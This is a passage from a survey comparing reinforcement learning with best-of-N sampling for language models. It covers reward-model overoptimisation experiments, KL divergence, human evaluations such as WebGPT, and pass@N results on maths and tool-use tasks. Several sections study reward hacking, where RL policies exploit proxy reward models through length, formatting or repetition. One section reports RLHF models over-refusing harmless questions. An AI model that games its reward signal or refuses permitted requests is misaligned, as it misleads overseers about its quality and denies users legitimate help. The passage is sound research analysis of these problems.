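After an RL run, a developer knows the reward-model score and has an estimate of the KL divergence. How far the run falls below the theoretical frontier indicates how efficiently it used its KL. The theory cannot predict this efficiency in advance, because the formula for the optimum describes where an ideal optimiser would end up and does not account for learning rates, batch sizes, or the need for one set of parameters to serve every prompt.

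The bounds for inaccurate reward models are even harder to apply, because they cover the worst case and leave out constants. If a reward model misorders one pair in ten, N times the pairwise error reaches 1 at N = 10. A win rate cannot fall by more than 1, so from N = 10 onward the bound guarantees nothing, even though best-of-16 with such a reward model may work well. The theorems explain why an optimal N exists, but finding it for a real reward model requires gold scores.

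Sriraman and Block extend their result to win rates against opponents other than the base policy, such as an RL-trained policy, but this introduces a factor L, the largest ratio of the opponent's probability for a response to the base policy's. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, so it can't exceed the logarithm of L. For an opponent with a KL divergence of 12 nats from the base policy, L is therefore at least e^12, or about 163,000, and the bound is informative only if the reward model gets fewer than one pair in 163,000 wrong. Comparing best-of-N with a strongly optimised policy therefore requires measurement.

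Both papers also measure the reward model's error on responses from the base policy. This error is informative when N is small, because best-of-N can raise the probability of any response by at most a factor of N. RL has no such cap, and a run that ends at 12 nats typically produces responses that its base policy would almost never have written. The reward model's accuracy on base samples gives little information about its accuracy on those responses. They may be responses that people really do prefer, or they may exploit a flaw in the reward model that best-of-64 would rarely encounter. Both outcomes are possible at the same proxy reward, KL divergence and measured error, so telling them apart requires gold scores for the trained policy's own responses.

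## Experiments with a model standing in for the human judge

Collecting gold scores from people for a trained policy's responses is expensive. An overoptimisation curve needs reliable scores at many points along a run, and neighbouring points often differ only slightly. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of the human judge. They optimised a policy against smaller reward models with both RL and best-of-N. Several later teams have used the same set-up.

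### A reward model as the judge

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT. Gao and colleagues generated pairs of responses to the same prompt and marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred, producing 100,000 comparisons without new human labels. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. The base policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fine-tuned on InstructGPT's human demonstrations. They optimised it against each proxy, by PPO or by best-of-N, and scored the results with the gold model. The experiment treats the gold score as correct, so any difference between it and the proxy's score is the proxy's error.

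One prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From N = 100 to N = 1,000, the selected answer was a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 and −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about potholes, which scored 0.95 and 0.55. Scores on single prompts are this erratic, and smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. The gold model also scored the pothole sentence above "A sponge", so it is clearly an imperfect substitute for a person.

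### Two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the average gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, with the base policy's own reward set to zero. A different formula fits each method:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In both formulas α controls the early gain and β the later decline.

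The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). (A figure caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β as the maximum score.) For RL, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is β · e^(α/β − 1).

Dividing each curve by its own peak removes the constants and leaves only the shape:

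| KL divergence, relative to the KL at the method's own peak | Best-of-N: share of peak gain | RL: share of peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

RL's curve is flatter around its peak, so stopping too late reduces the gold reward less. Best-of-N loses its whole gain at four times the KL at which it peaks, but reaching that point takes a very large N. If the peak were at 2 nats (about N = 19), the gold reward would return to its starting value at 8 nats (about N = 8,100).

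Some of the gap between proxy and gold reward would exist even if the proxy's errors were pure noise. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. Selecting responses that score two points above average on the proxy then gains only one point of gold reward, because half of the proxy's increase is noise. The gold reward would still rise with the proxy, so such noise cannot explain a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and continue to reward length after it stops helping. Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods. For RL, α hardly changed with proxy size, so the benefit of a larger proxy came from the smaller β.

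### The prediction at N = 60,000

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula when they had data only up to N = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-N up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. Empirical laws in machine learning are rarely tested on data collected after the formula was chosen. However, the test was less demanding than the sixty-fold increase in N suggests, because d, the square root of the KL divergence, rose only from about 2.4 to 3.2.

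The RL formula has weaker support. Gao and colleagues fitted it to the low-KL part of each run and checked it on the rest, but they had chosen it after trying several formulas on the full data. The formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they expect it to fail close to the base policy. A version without this defect extrapolated worse.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tried the RL formula on DPO, IPO and SLiC. They used Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-N law, fitted about as well. The finding that the gold reward rises and then falls therefore seems more dependable than the claim that each kind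 of optimisation has its own formula.

### The ranking depends on the horizontal axis

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, RL used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same gain in gold reward, and its gold reward began to fall at a much higher KL. Best-of-N searches close to the base policy, and its KL grows roughly with the logarithm of N. Each RL step starts from the policy produced by the previous step, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

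Most of this difference disappears when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, and a given rise in proxy reward brings a similar gold reward under either method. This suggests that overoptimisation depends largely on how far the proxy reward has risen.

The two curves differ, though. At first, RL had to raise the proxy reward further than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward later peaked higher. This higher peak is the experiment's most favourable result for the idea that RL adds something selection cannot, since it compares each method at its best. Gao and colleagues do not explain it. One possibility is that best-of-N picks whichever response the proxy overrates most on each prompt, while RL has to learn patterns that raise the score across many prompts, so some of the proxy's one-off errors average out.

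A developer could not simply collect this advantage, because finding either peak requires gold scores.

### What is left of matched KL

Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare how much different methods optimise. A policy can change in ways that don't affect the reward, and those changes still add to its KL. Suppose a base policy opens half of its answers with "Sure", and training makes it open all of them that way, although this changes neither reward model's scores. The KL rises by log 2, or 0.69 nats. Ten independent habits of this kind would add 6.9 nats, more than the total KL of best-of-1,000.

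A policy can also change a lot on a few prompts while its average KL stays small. For example, the base policy might give a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts on a topic that makes up 1% of prompts. If training made the policy give that answer every time the topic came up, the average KL would rise by only 0.07 nats, about a third of the KL of best-of-2.

Best-of-N changes the probabilities of responses only through the reward model's ranking of the samples, so two responses with equal scores keep the same relative probability. RL also drifts in ways that don't affect the score, and this drift counts toward its KL when the two methods are compared at equal KL.

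This makes matched KL a weaker condition for a fair comparison, but still a useful one. If best-of-N is ahead at equal KL, the RL policy's divergence may come from irrelevant changes, and more training might close the gap. If RL is ahead, the result is more impressive, but only if best-of-N has not passed its peak gold reward. Beyond that point, an RL policy with the same KL may have the higher gold reward because it has optimised the proxy less. Reporting the proxy rewards for both methods would reveal this. KL is also still commonly used to compare RL methods with each other. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), for example, compares a new algorithm with PPO by plotting reward against KL at several penalty strengths, and finds very similar curves.

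An experiment in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* illustrates the problem with current small models. Its base policies come from the open Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families and have between 1 and 2 billion parameters, and the gold reward is the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models. The team compared RL with best-of-N at 4 nats, close to the limit of its pool of 256 samples per prompt. For each method it calculated how much of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward:

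| Base policy | Proxy built on | Best-of-N, unmatched share | RL, unmatched share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 24% | 14% |
| Qwen | Llama | 28% | −14% |
| Llama | Qwen | 37% | 45% |
| Llama | Llama | 34% | 17% |

A negative share means that the gold reward rose by more than the proxy. RL has the smaller share in three of the four pairings, which seems to favour it, but equal KL here means comparing heavy selection with RL that has barely started. Best-of-N needs about 150 samples to reach 4 nats, while the RL runs passed 4 nats so early that the team had to evaluate every ten steps to measure them near that point. The RL runs continued for 600 steps and ended between 112 and 261 nats, with unmatched shares between 41% and 66%.

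In the same experiment, RL learned to exploit formatting in the pairing where both models were Qwen. When the team removed the formatting from the final RL responses and scored them again, they found that it accounted for 35% of the growth in the gap between proxy and gold reward. Best-of-N from the same policy, against the same kind of proxy, showed no such effect, probably because it can only choose among layouts the base policy already produces. At least this harmful part of the change in behaviour therefore required training.

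### How much depends on the PPO settings

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in all their RL runs except those that tested the penalty itself. The objective therefore did not discourage drift from the initial policy, which partly explains the high KL of their RL policies.

A stronger KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL, as the theory predicts, but surprisingly it did not measurably raise the gold reward. It affected the gold reward in the same way as stopping the run earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to the hyperparameters, and they mostly used default values for PPO. A better-tuned run might have used less KL or reached a different peak. Best-of-N has almost nothing to tune, so any poor tuning would have hurt only RL.

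They also used one model family and one set of prompts, although they saw visually similar curves in WebGPT's question-answering task. Policy size mattered less than they expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation than the smaller policy, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

### Reproductions and a partial remedy

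*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reproduced the main trends with open models. The base policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the proxy reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences supplied the gold scores. The team ran best-of-N up to N = 12,500, which took about 700 GPU hours for 1,000 prompts. Even at that N, it had difficulty seeing overoptimisation until it flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. With fairly clean labels, an operator who uses best-of-16 or best-of-64 may never get near the point where gold scores start to fall.

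The paper plots best-of-N up to a KL divergence of about 8 nats and PPO up to 150, but it calculates the divergence differently for each, so equal values on the two graphs do not indicate equal KL. For best-of-N it uses the formula based on N. For PPO it averages half the squared logarithm of the probability ratio, an estimate that is accurate only near the base policy. If the logarithm were 12 for every response, the true KL divergence would be 12 nats and the estimate would be 72.

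As a remedy, the paper proposes training five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. The optimiser then uses either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. Under best-of-N, both versions eliminated overoptimisation and improved the final gold reward over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Under PPO, they reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a penalty of 0.2, which clearly lowered the gold reward.

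A reward model that passes a best-of-N test may therefore still fail under RL. For example, when asked for the airport closest to Seattle, best-of-12,500 with a single reward model returned one slightly garbled sentence, while the PPO policy wrote a long paragraph that repeated, with small variations, that the airport is a major hub for several airlines. The base policy would rarely produce such a paragraph, so best-of-N would rarely have one to select.

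More preference data delays the decline. Gao and colleagues found that proxies of any size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. More data helped beyond that point, but they found no clear formula for the improvement. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Log M itself fit almost as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, compared with 99.2% for the square root. Both fits imply sharply diminishing returns from collecting more labels.

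The paper obtained nearly the same fit when it replaced best-of-N with the KL-regularised optimum, the policy that RL aims for. But it approximated that optimum by reweighting a pool of 8,192 samples from the base policy and did not train a policy with RL. Its results therefore cannot show whether PPO or GRPO follows the same law, or whether a trained policy finds good or bad responses outside that pool.

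### How well the substitute judge represents people

All these experiments measure the gap between a proxy and a gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and people. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), which uses a similar set-up, reports that its gold model predicted held-out human preferences with 75.2% accuracy. Proxy and gold models may also share mistakes, because both are language models with similar training. A policy that exploits a shared mistake would score better on both, and RL, which moves further from the base policy, has more opportunity to find one. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer to human judges.

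*AlpacaFarm*, a simulation framework from 2023, prompts language models to imitate human annotators at about a forty-fifth of the cost of crowdworkers. It includes implementations of PPO, best-of-N and several other methods. The simulated annotators use different prompts and underlying models, and some of their labels are flipped at random, because without this variation the simulation did not reproduce the overoptimisation seen with human feedback. The team also trained and evaluated eleven models on 10,000 pairs of human feedback and found that the methods ranked in the same order as in the simulation. The framework's PPO implementation improved the win rate against Davinci003, an OpenAI model, by 10%.

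Agreement between simulated and human judges on the order of methods helps a researcher choose what to try next. It is weaker evidence about the size of any lead, which affects how many samples best-of-N would need to match PPO. If PPO leads best-of-16 by two points with a simulated judge and by eight with people, the order is the same, but the number of samples needed could be very different.

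## Comparisons judged by people

Few published experiments have used human judges to compare RL with best-of-N from the same base policy, and the most detailed one favoured best-of-N. The main results date from 2020 to 2022 and come from models far weaker than today's, so their percentages no longer apply. The reasons for those results are still useful because they depend on how the two methods work.

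### WebGPT

Nakano and colleagues trained GPT-3 models to answer questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum. The model used a text-only web browser to search, follow links and quote passages for up to 100 actions, then wrote an answer based on the quotes. The base policy learned to browse and answer by imitating about 6,000 human demonstrations. The team trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons of answers and used it for both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. Best-of-64 ran 64 complete browsing sessions for each question and returned the answer with the highest score.

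With 175-billion-parameter models, labelers preferred best-of-64 answers to the base policy's 68% of the time, and the RL-trained model's answers to the base policy's 58% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these win rates correspond to leads of 0.75 and 0.32 reward points, which implies that best-of-64 would beat the RL-trained model in about 61% of direct comparisons.

The team also tried drawing the 64 samples from the RL-trained model. This was hardly better than drawing them from the base policy, so the team left RL out of its main evaluations and used best-of-64 from a model that had only imitated people. Labelers still preferred the final system's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

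### Why RL gained less

Nakano and colleagues offer four possible explanations but did not run experiments to tell them apart. The simplest is that best-of-64 uses far more computation on each question, and making many attempts may help on any task.

Browsing may add to this advantage, because a model can't know what a page contains before opening it. If one session in ten finds a very good source, at least one of 64 sessions will find it 99.9% of the time, and the reward model can compare the finished answers. An RL-trained policy that searched twice as well would find the source in only one session in five. If this explains much of the result, WebGPT overstates what best-of-N would achieve in ordinary conversation. However, WebGPT also reports that the answering phase explained slightly more of the variation in reward than browsing did. Much of the difference between good and bad samples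 therefore arose after the model had collected its quotes, when knowing which pages had turned out to be useful no longer mattered.

The reward model's training data may also have favoured best-of-N. Most of the answers in it came from the base policy and best-of-N, so the reward model had seen few answers like those RL produced. The results from a second reward model, which the team used to estimate human preferences, support this explanation. It predicted those preferences well except when RL had optimised the policy, which suggests that RL found answers that reward models overrated, even reward models trained on different labels.

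The remaining explanation is that RL, unlike best-of-N, needs tuning. A single PPO iteration took several hours, and the team used human evaluations sparingly because they were noisy and expensive. It did use them to compare a couple of stopping points for the 175-billion-parameter run, which it ended after 18 iterations. A better-tuned run might have won more than 58% of comparisons.

Tuning the base policy also mattered, and by itself closed much of the gap that the team had first seen. Researchers who tuned only their RL run would have credited RL with the whole gain, and this may be the paper's most useful lesson for anyone reading a claim about RL. If "much" meant half of the gap in reward points, the RL-trained model would have won about 66% of comparisons with the untuned base policy, instead of the 58% it won against the tuned one.

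Nakano and colleagues give two reasons why adding RL to best-of-64 helped so little. Both methods optimise the same reward model, so using both can exploit the same errors further. RL also makes a policy's responses less varied, which leaves best-of-N with fewer different answers to choose from.

### Why 98.5% became 68%

The reward model scores a best-of-64 response above one from the base policy 98.5% of the time, but labelers preferred the best-of-64 response only 68% of the time.

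The reward model's mistakes in selecting answers cause part of this gap, but people also disagree with one another. WebGPT's labelers agreed on only 73% of comparisons. If each labeler independently picks the answer most labelers would prefer with probability p, two labelers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.73 when p is about 0.84. If some comparisons are easier than others, the average p is lower than that.

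If a selector always ranked answers as the majority would, its choice would be the majority's favourite in 98.5% of pairs but would therefore win only about 83% of individual votes (0.985 × 0.84 + 0.015 × 0.16). On this rough calculation, disagreement between labelers accounts for about half of the 30-point gap, and selector error for the rest. The estimate ignores ties and assumes that comparing a best-of-64 answer with an ordinary one was as hard as a typical comparison. If it was easier, selector error accounts for more of the gap.

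A better reward model could therefore have raised the 68% considerably without any change to the policy. It could also have helped RL, which learned from the same scores, so WebGPT compares the two methods only for this reward model.

Some faults survive selection because the base policy and the reward model share them. Nakano and colleagues sampled 64 answers to the question "What does a wedding look like?" Twenty contained the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture. Best-of-64 would have returned the answer with the highest reward-model score, which noted that there is no standard American wedding but still assumed that the question was about America.

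### One sample against sixty-four

In WebGPT, best-of-64 ran 64 browsing sessions per question and the RL-trained model ran one, so the comparison did not hold computation equal. The RL run stopped at a KL divergence of about 12 nats from the base policy, while best-of-64 is at most 3.17 nats from it. Best-of-64 gained more than RL while staying much closer to the base policy, but that doesn't show it would beat an RL-trained model given the same computation per question.

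The paper contains two comparisons with equal numbers of samples. With one sample each, the RL-trained model beat the base policy 58% of the time. With 64 samples each, RL gave no significant benefit. RL was therefore useful when the operator could afford only one answer per question, and Nakano and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. (They also weighed the number of samples against the size of the model, which is a separate question about cost.)

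The win rates allow a rough estimate of how many samples best-of-N would have needed to match WebGPT's RL-trained model. If rewards for a question follow a normal distribution, the best of 64 samples lies on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. Labelers valued that selection at 0.75 reward points, or about 0.32 points per standard deviation. The RL-trained model's lead over the base policy was also about 0.32 points. Reaching one standard deviation above the mean takes about four samples, so best-of-4 would probably have matched the RL-trained model. This assumes that the gains labelers see grow in proportion to the reward model's scores. If the reward model's errors had already reduced the gains at N = 64, fewer than four samples might have been enough.

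### Summaries at equal reward

Stiennon and colleagues instead compared the methods at equal average reward-model scores. They produced progressively higher scores by weakening the KL penalty for PPO and raising N for best-of-N. At the same score, labelers judged the two methods' summaries to be similar in quality, although the PPO policies were further from the base policy in KL divergence. Gao and colleagues later found much the same using a reward model in place of the labelers.

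The paper reports this result in two sentences of an appendix, without the win rates or the values of N, so nobody can tell how close "similar" was. The appendix does list the policies that labelers compared directly while the team collected training data for its next reward model. In three of these pairings, both methods started from the same 1.3-billion-parameter base policy and optimised the same reward model:

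| Best-of-N | KL divergence of best-of-N | KL divergence of the PPO policy | Human comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 8 | 1.2 nats | 3.8 nats | 752 |
| N = 64 | 3.2 nats | 9.4 nats | 218 |
| N = 512 | 5.2 nats | 19.0 nats | 216 |

The team may have paired these policies because their average rewards were similar, though the paper doesn't state this. If so, PPO needed about three to four times the KL divergence for the same reward, and the exchange rate for the last PPO policy would be about 512, far above the estimate of four for WebGPT. A higher rate is plausible because the PPO runs for summaries lasted a million episodes and moved further from the base policy. With rates this different, one system's exchange rate is a poor guide to another's.

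In the paper's best-known result, which does not include best-of-N, people preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model's summaries to those written by the Reddit users 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Human feedback therefore improved summaries more than a tenfold increase in parameters did on this task, but the result doesn't show that RL was needed to make use of that feedback. The appendix result suggests that best-of-N with a large enough N would have produced summaries of similar quality.

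Temperature, which controls how random the samples are, makes such comparisons harder. In its final human evaluations, the team sampled from every model at temperature zero, where a model always chooses the most probable next word, because this gave the best summaries. Best-of-N needs samples that differ, so the team drew those at a temperature of 0.7. The average candidate was therefore worse than the base policy's output at temperature zero, and best-of-N used some of its samples to make up the difference. A control should compare best-of-N with the base policy both at the base policy's best temperature and at the temperature used for sampling.

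Length also complicates the comparison, because longer summaries explained about a third of the PPO model's lead over the supervised model at 6.7 billion parameters. The reward model was biased towards length, so best-of-N would also tend to select longer summaries. Comparing either method only with the base policy would count that extra length as an improvement in quality.

The paper also reports how well the reward model ranked two samples from the same policy, as best-of-N sampling requires. Its rankings matched labelers' on 69.7% of pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, but on only 62.3% of pairs from the PPO model of the same size. Labelers' agreement with one another also fell, from about 71% to 60%, though the second figure has a standard error of six points. RL seems to produce summaries that are more alike, or that differ in ways people care less about. This fits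 WebGPT's finding that selecting among an RL-trained model's samples added little.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Anthropic's early papers extended human comparisons from summaries and search to open conversation. For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) collected about 6,000 comparisons from crowdworkers who asked models for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. The comparisons tested prompts, not RL or best-of-N, and used one response from each model (N = 1). The main prompt contained 14 example conversations and about 4,600 words.

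Prompting is a control that needs even less compute than best-of-N. In these experiments, the prompt clearly reduced the toxicity of large models' text, although none of its examples showed the assistant refusing a harmful request. If a developer compares an RL-trained assistant with an unprompted model, a prompt alone may be enough to produce part of the apparent gain in harmlessness.

In Askell and colleagues' study, crowdworkers' ratings rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters but hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion. The team did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable, and blamed the crowdworkers' limited training and their incentive to finish quickly. When such judges find RL and best-of-N equally good, the methods may still differ in ways that the judges miss. A tie in Stiennon and colleagues' study is more likely to be meaningful, because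 they trained their labelers closely and found that the labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on one set of summaries.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used RL to train models of up to 52 billion parameters. They trained their base policy without human demonstrations, using context distillation to make it behave as if it had read a prompt like the one above. Crowdworkers then talked to pairs of models, either asking for help or trying to provoke harmful replies (red-teaming). They rated the RL-trained models as more helpful than the base policy, and those trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness as much less harmful.

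The paper's main graph compares the RL-trained models with the context-distilled ones but omits best-of-N. Crowdworkers compared several levels of rejection sampling in a separate test. The gain in the main graph therefore reflects both the information in the human feedback and the effect of RL.

Their procedure does address one of the explanations for WebGPT's weak RL result. The team collected comparisons in three stages, first from its initial models, then from best-of-N sampling with early reward models, and finally from RL-trained models that it updated roughly every week. The reward model was therefore continually trained on the kind of response that RL was producing. Crowdworkers clearly preferred models trained this way to those trained on a fixed set of comparisons, and a controlled experiment using equal amounts of data supported the result.

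A fair best-of-N control for this procedure would use the final reward model, which is trained on all the weekly labels. If the control used an early reward model, the comparison would measure the value of the later labels as well as that of RL. But RL-trained policies produced some of the responses that the final reward model learned from, so best-of-N could benefit from RL even without sampling from an RL-trained model.

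The qualities a reward model measures can matter more than the choice of method. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and that those trained only on harmlessness did much worse than chance at judging helpfulness. A helpfulness-only reward model therefore tends to score the more harmful reply higher. RL against such a reward model produced assistants that were far easier to red-team, and best-of-N with the same reward model would also favour harmful replies whenever the base policy generated them. A developer would have to run both methods to find out how much harm RL adds.

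### Refusals and honesty

Few studies, even among those from 2025 and 2026, use human judges to compare the safety of best-of-N and RLHF (harmlessness, refusal or honesty) with the same reward model for both methods. A 2022 red-teaming study by Ganguli and colleagues included both rejection-sampling and RLHF models, but those models are now four years old.

More recent papers usually test only one of the two methods. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) used Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data to study how versions of best-of-N with an added penalty perform and how sensitive they are to the penalty's strength. The results can help an operator choose between selection rules, but they don't show whether RL would be safer.

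*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) compared its own method with two based on RLHF, Reward Soup and Safe-RLHF. In a human evaluation, the two RLHF-based methods had win rates of 58.6% and 55.0% for harmlessness but only 38.4% and 31.8% for helpfulness. Their models also refused more of the harmless factual questions in the TruthfulQA test. The paper suggests that RLHF had overoptimised harmlessness and made the models too cautious.

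That explanation is plausible, but best-of-N could produce the same behaviour. Suppose a base policy refuses a harmless question 5% of the time, and the reward model always scores a refusal above an answer. Best-of-16 would then refuse 56% of the time, and best-of-64 96%. If best-of-N and RL both refuse too often, the reward model is the likely cause. If only the RL-trained model does, the cause is more likely to be RL itself or how far the model moved from the base policy.

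Red-teaming can expose a weakness in best-of-N that ordinary prompts would not. If a base policy gives a harmful reply to 5% of prompts on some topic, a selector that recognises harm will almost always find a safe alternative among 16 samples. But an attacker may find a prompt for which each sample has a 90% chance of being harmful. The selector would then have no safe reply to choose 19% of the time. RL can change how the model responds to such prompts, but only if training covers similar attacks or the model generalises to them. A safety comparison therefore needs attackers who can adapt to each method separately.

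These comparisons cover honesty no better. People judged 75% of the WebGPT best-of-64 system's answers to TruthfulQA questions to be true, and 54% to be both true and informative. The system did better than GPT-3 on both measures, but it also had web access and was trained on human demonstrations, so the result does not isolate the effect of selection. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF improved large models on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which checks whether the model assigns the highest probability to the true answer. Best-of-N does not change these probabilities, so comparing it with RLHF would require a test in which the models write their own answers.

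Practical obstacles help explain why so few papers run both methods. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025), which proposes a new training method, notes that PPO requires holding several large models in memory at once and takes more effort than open-source teams can usually manage. It did not use best-of-N in its evaluation, on the grounds that all the methods followed the same standard benchmark procedure. In such a procedure, each trained model produces one response per prompt, which makes the scores easy to compare but can't show whether the untrained model would have matched the trained ones with a few more samples.

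## Language tasks with checkable answers

Mathematics, programming and tool use allow a cleaner comparison of RL and best-of-N than open conversation, because a program can check whether a response is correct. For example, it can compare an answer with a reference or run code against tests. Researchers call RL on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The checks replace the learned reward model, so a reward model's errors can't explain why one method did better. Pass@N also shows whether the base policy can produce a correct answer within N attempts.

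Pass@N assumes a perfect selector, so it overstates how well best-of-N can perform when nobody can check the answers at the time of use. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, pass@64 is 96%, but a majority vote over the same 64 answers would usually fail if one particular wrong answer appeared in 20% of them. A selector is nearly perfect only when the check itself is available, as when a programmer already has the tests that the code must pass.

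### More solved at one attempt, fewer at a hundred

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@N to study what RLVR changes. For mathematics, they compared pretrained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with versions that other teams had trained with RL, mostly using GRPO. The RL-trained models were more accurate with one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then solved more problems on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at N = 128 than its RL-trained version. Tests on code and on mathematics problems with images showed the same pattern.

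A small example shows how the two curves can cross. Suppose a base policy solves each of two problems in 10% of its attempts, and RL produces a policy that always solves one and never solves the other. RL has raised pass@1 from 10% to 50%, but the base policy's pass@7 is 52%, while the RL-trained policy stays at 50% for any number of attempts. Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this, in which RL increased both the number of problems with success rates near 100% and the number with a success rate of zero.

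Lucky guesses could inflate pass@N in mathematics, where the checker tests only the final answer. The team therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to hard problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On the school mathematics set GSM8K, the base policy had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On problems from the 2024 AIME competition, the counts were five of six and four of six, respectively. These samples are small, but they give no sign that the base policies relied more on guessing than the RL-trained models.

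Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes existing correct answers more likely but does not add new ones. The problems that the RL-trained model solved on AIME were nearly a subset of those the base policy solved. They also claim that all the reasoning paths of the RL-trained models already exist in the base policies. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes from only two AIME problems, which can illustrate the claim but not establish it for every path. They generated 16 responses to each problem with the RL-trained model and measured how predictable each word was under the base policy. The responses resembled the more predictable part of the base policy's own output.

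The loss of coverage needs a separate explanation, because the KL-regularised optimum described earlier would not cause it. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, that optimum changes a success probability p to

p · e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p · e^(1/β))

which is never lower than p. With β at 0.2, a success probability of 1% becomes 60%, and one in a million becomes about one in 6,700. An ideal optimiser would therefore improve every problem that the base policy can solve, though it would leave the rarest successes rare. The losses probably arise because practical algorithms learn from a few samples per problem and adjust one set of parameters for all problems.

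Further experiments by Yue and colleagues fit this explanation. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems, pass@1 on those problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily. Drawing 32 responses per problem during training instead of eight improved pass@N slightly. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base policy's also helped a little, but the base policy stayed ahead. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse, which is surprising because the penalty is meant to keep the policy near its starting point.

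Yue and colleagues also compared six RL algorithms by subtracting each trained model's pass@1 from the base policy's pass@256. The gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for all six, which they interpret as room for better RL algorithms. It equally measures how much a perfect selector choosing among 256 base-policy samples would gain over a single sample from the trained model. An operator without such a selector could not gain those points by sampling.

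Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's responses, gave a different result. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base policy at every number of attempts. Distillation provides solutions from outside the base policy, whereas RLVR can only use solutions that the policy itself samples.

### Agents that shop and call tools

Pretraining data contain a lot of mathematics and code, so a base policy may already know many ways to solve such problems. Tool use seems more likely to require further training, because an agent has to issue commands in an exact format, read the results and stay on task for many turns, and the internet has few examples of this.

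Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, compared pretrained models with the versions that their developers released after further training, using 14 such pairs of open models from the Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. The models attempted each task up to 128 times on three benchmarks: BFCL and ACEBench, which test tool calls, and WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the agent must buy a product that fully matches a request. Post-trained models usually led with one attempt, but pretrained models overtook them in most settings as the number of attempts increased.

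The largest Gemma model, with 31 billion parameters, shows the change most clearly. The figures are shares of WebShop tasks:

| Result over 128 attempts | Pretrained | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Solved sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

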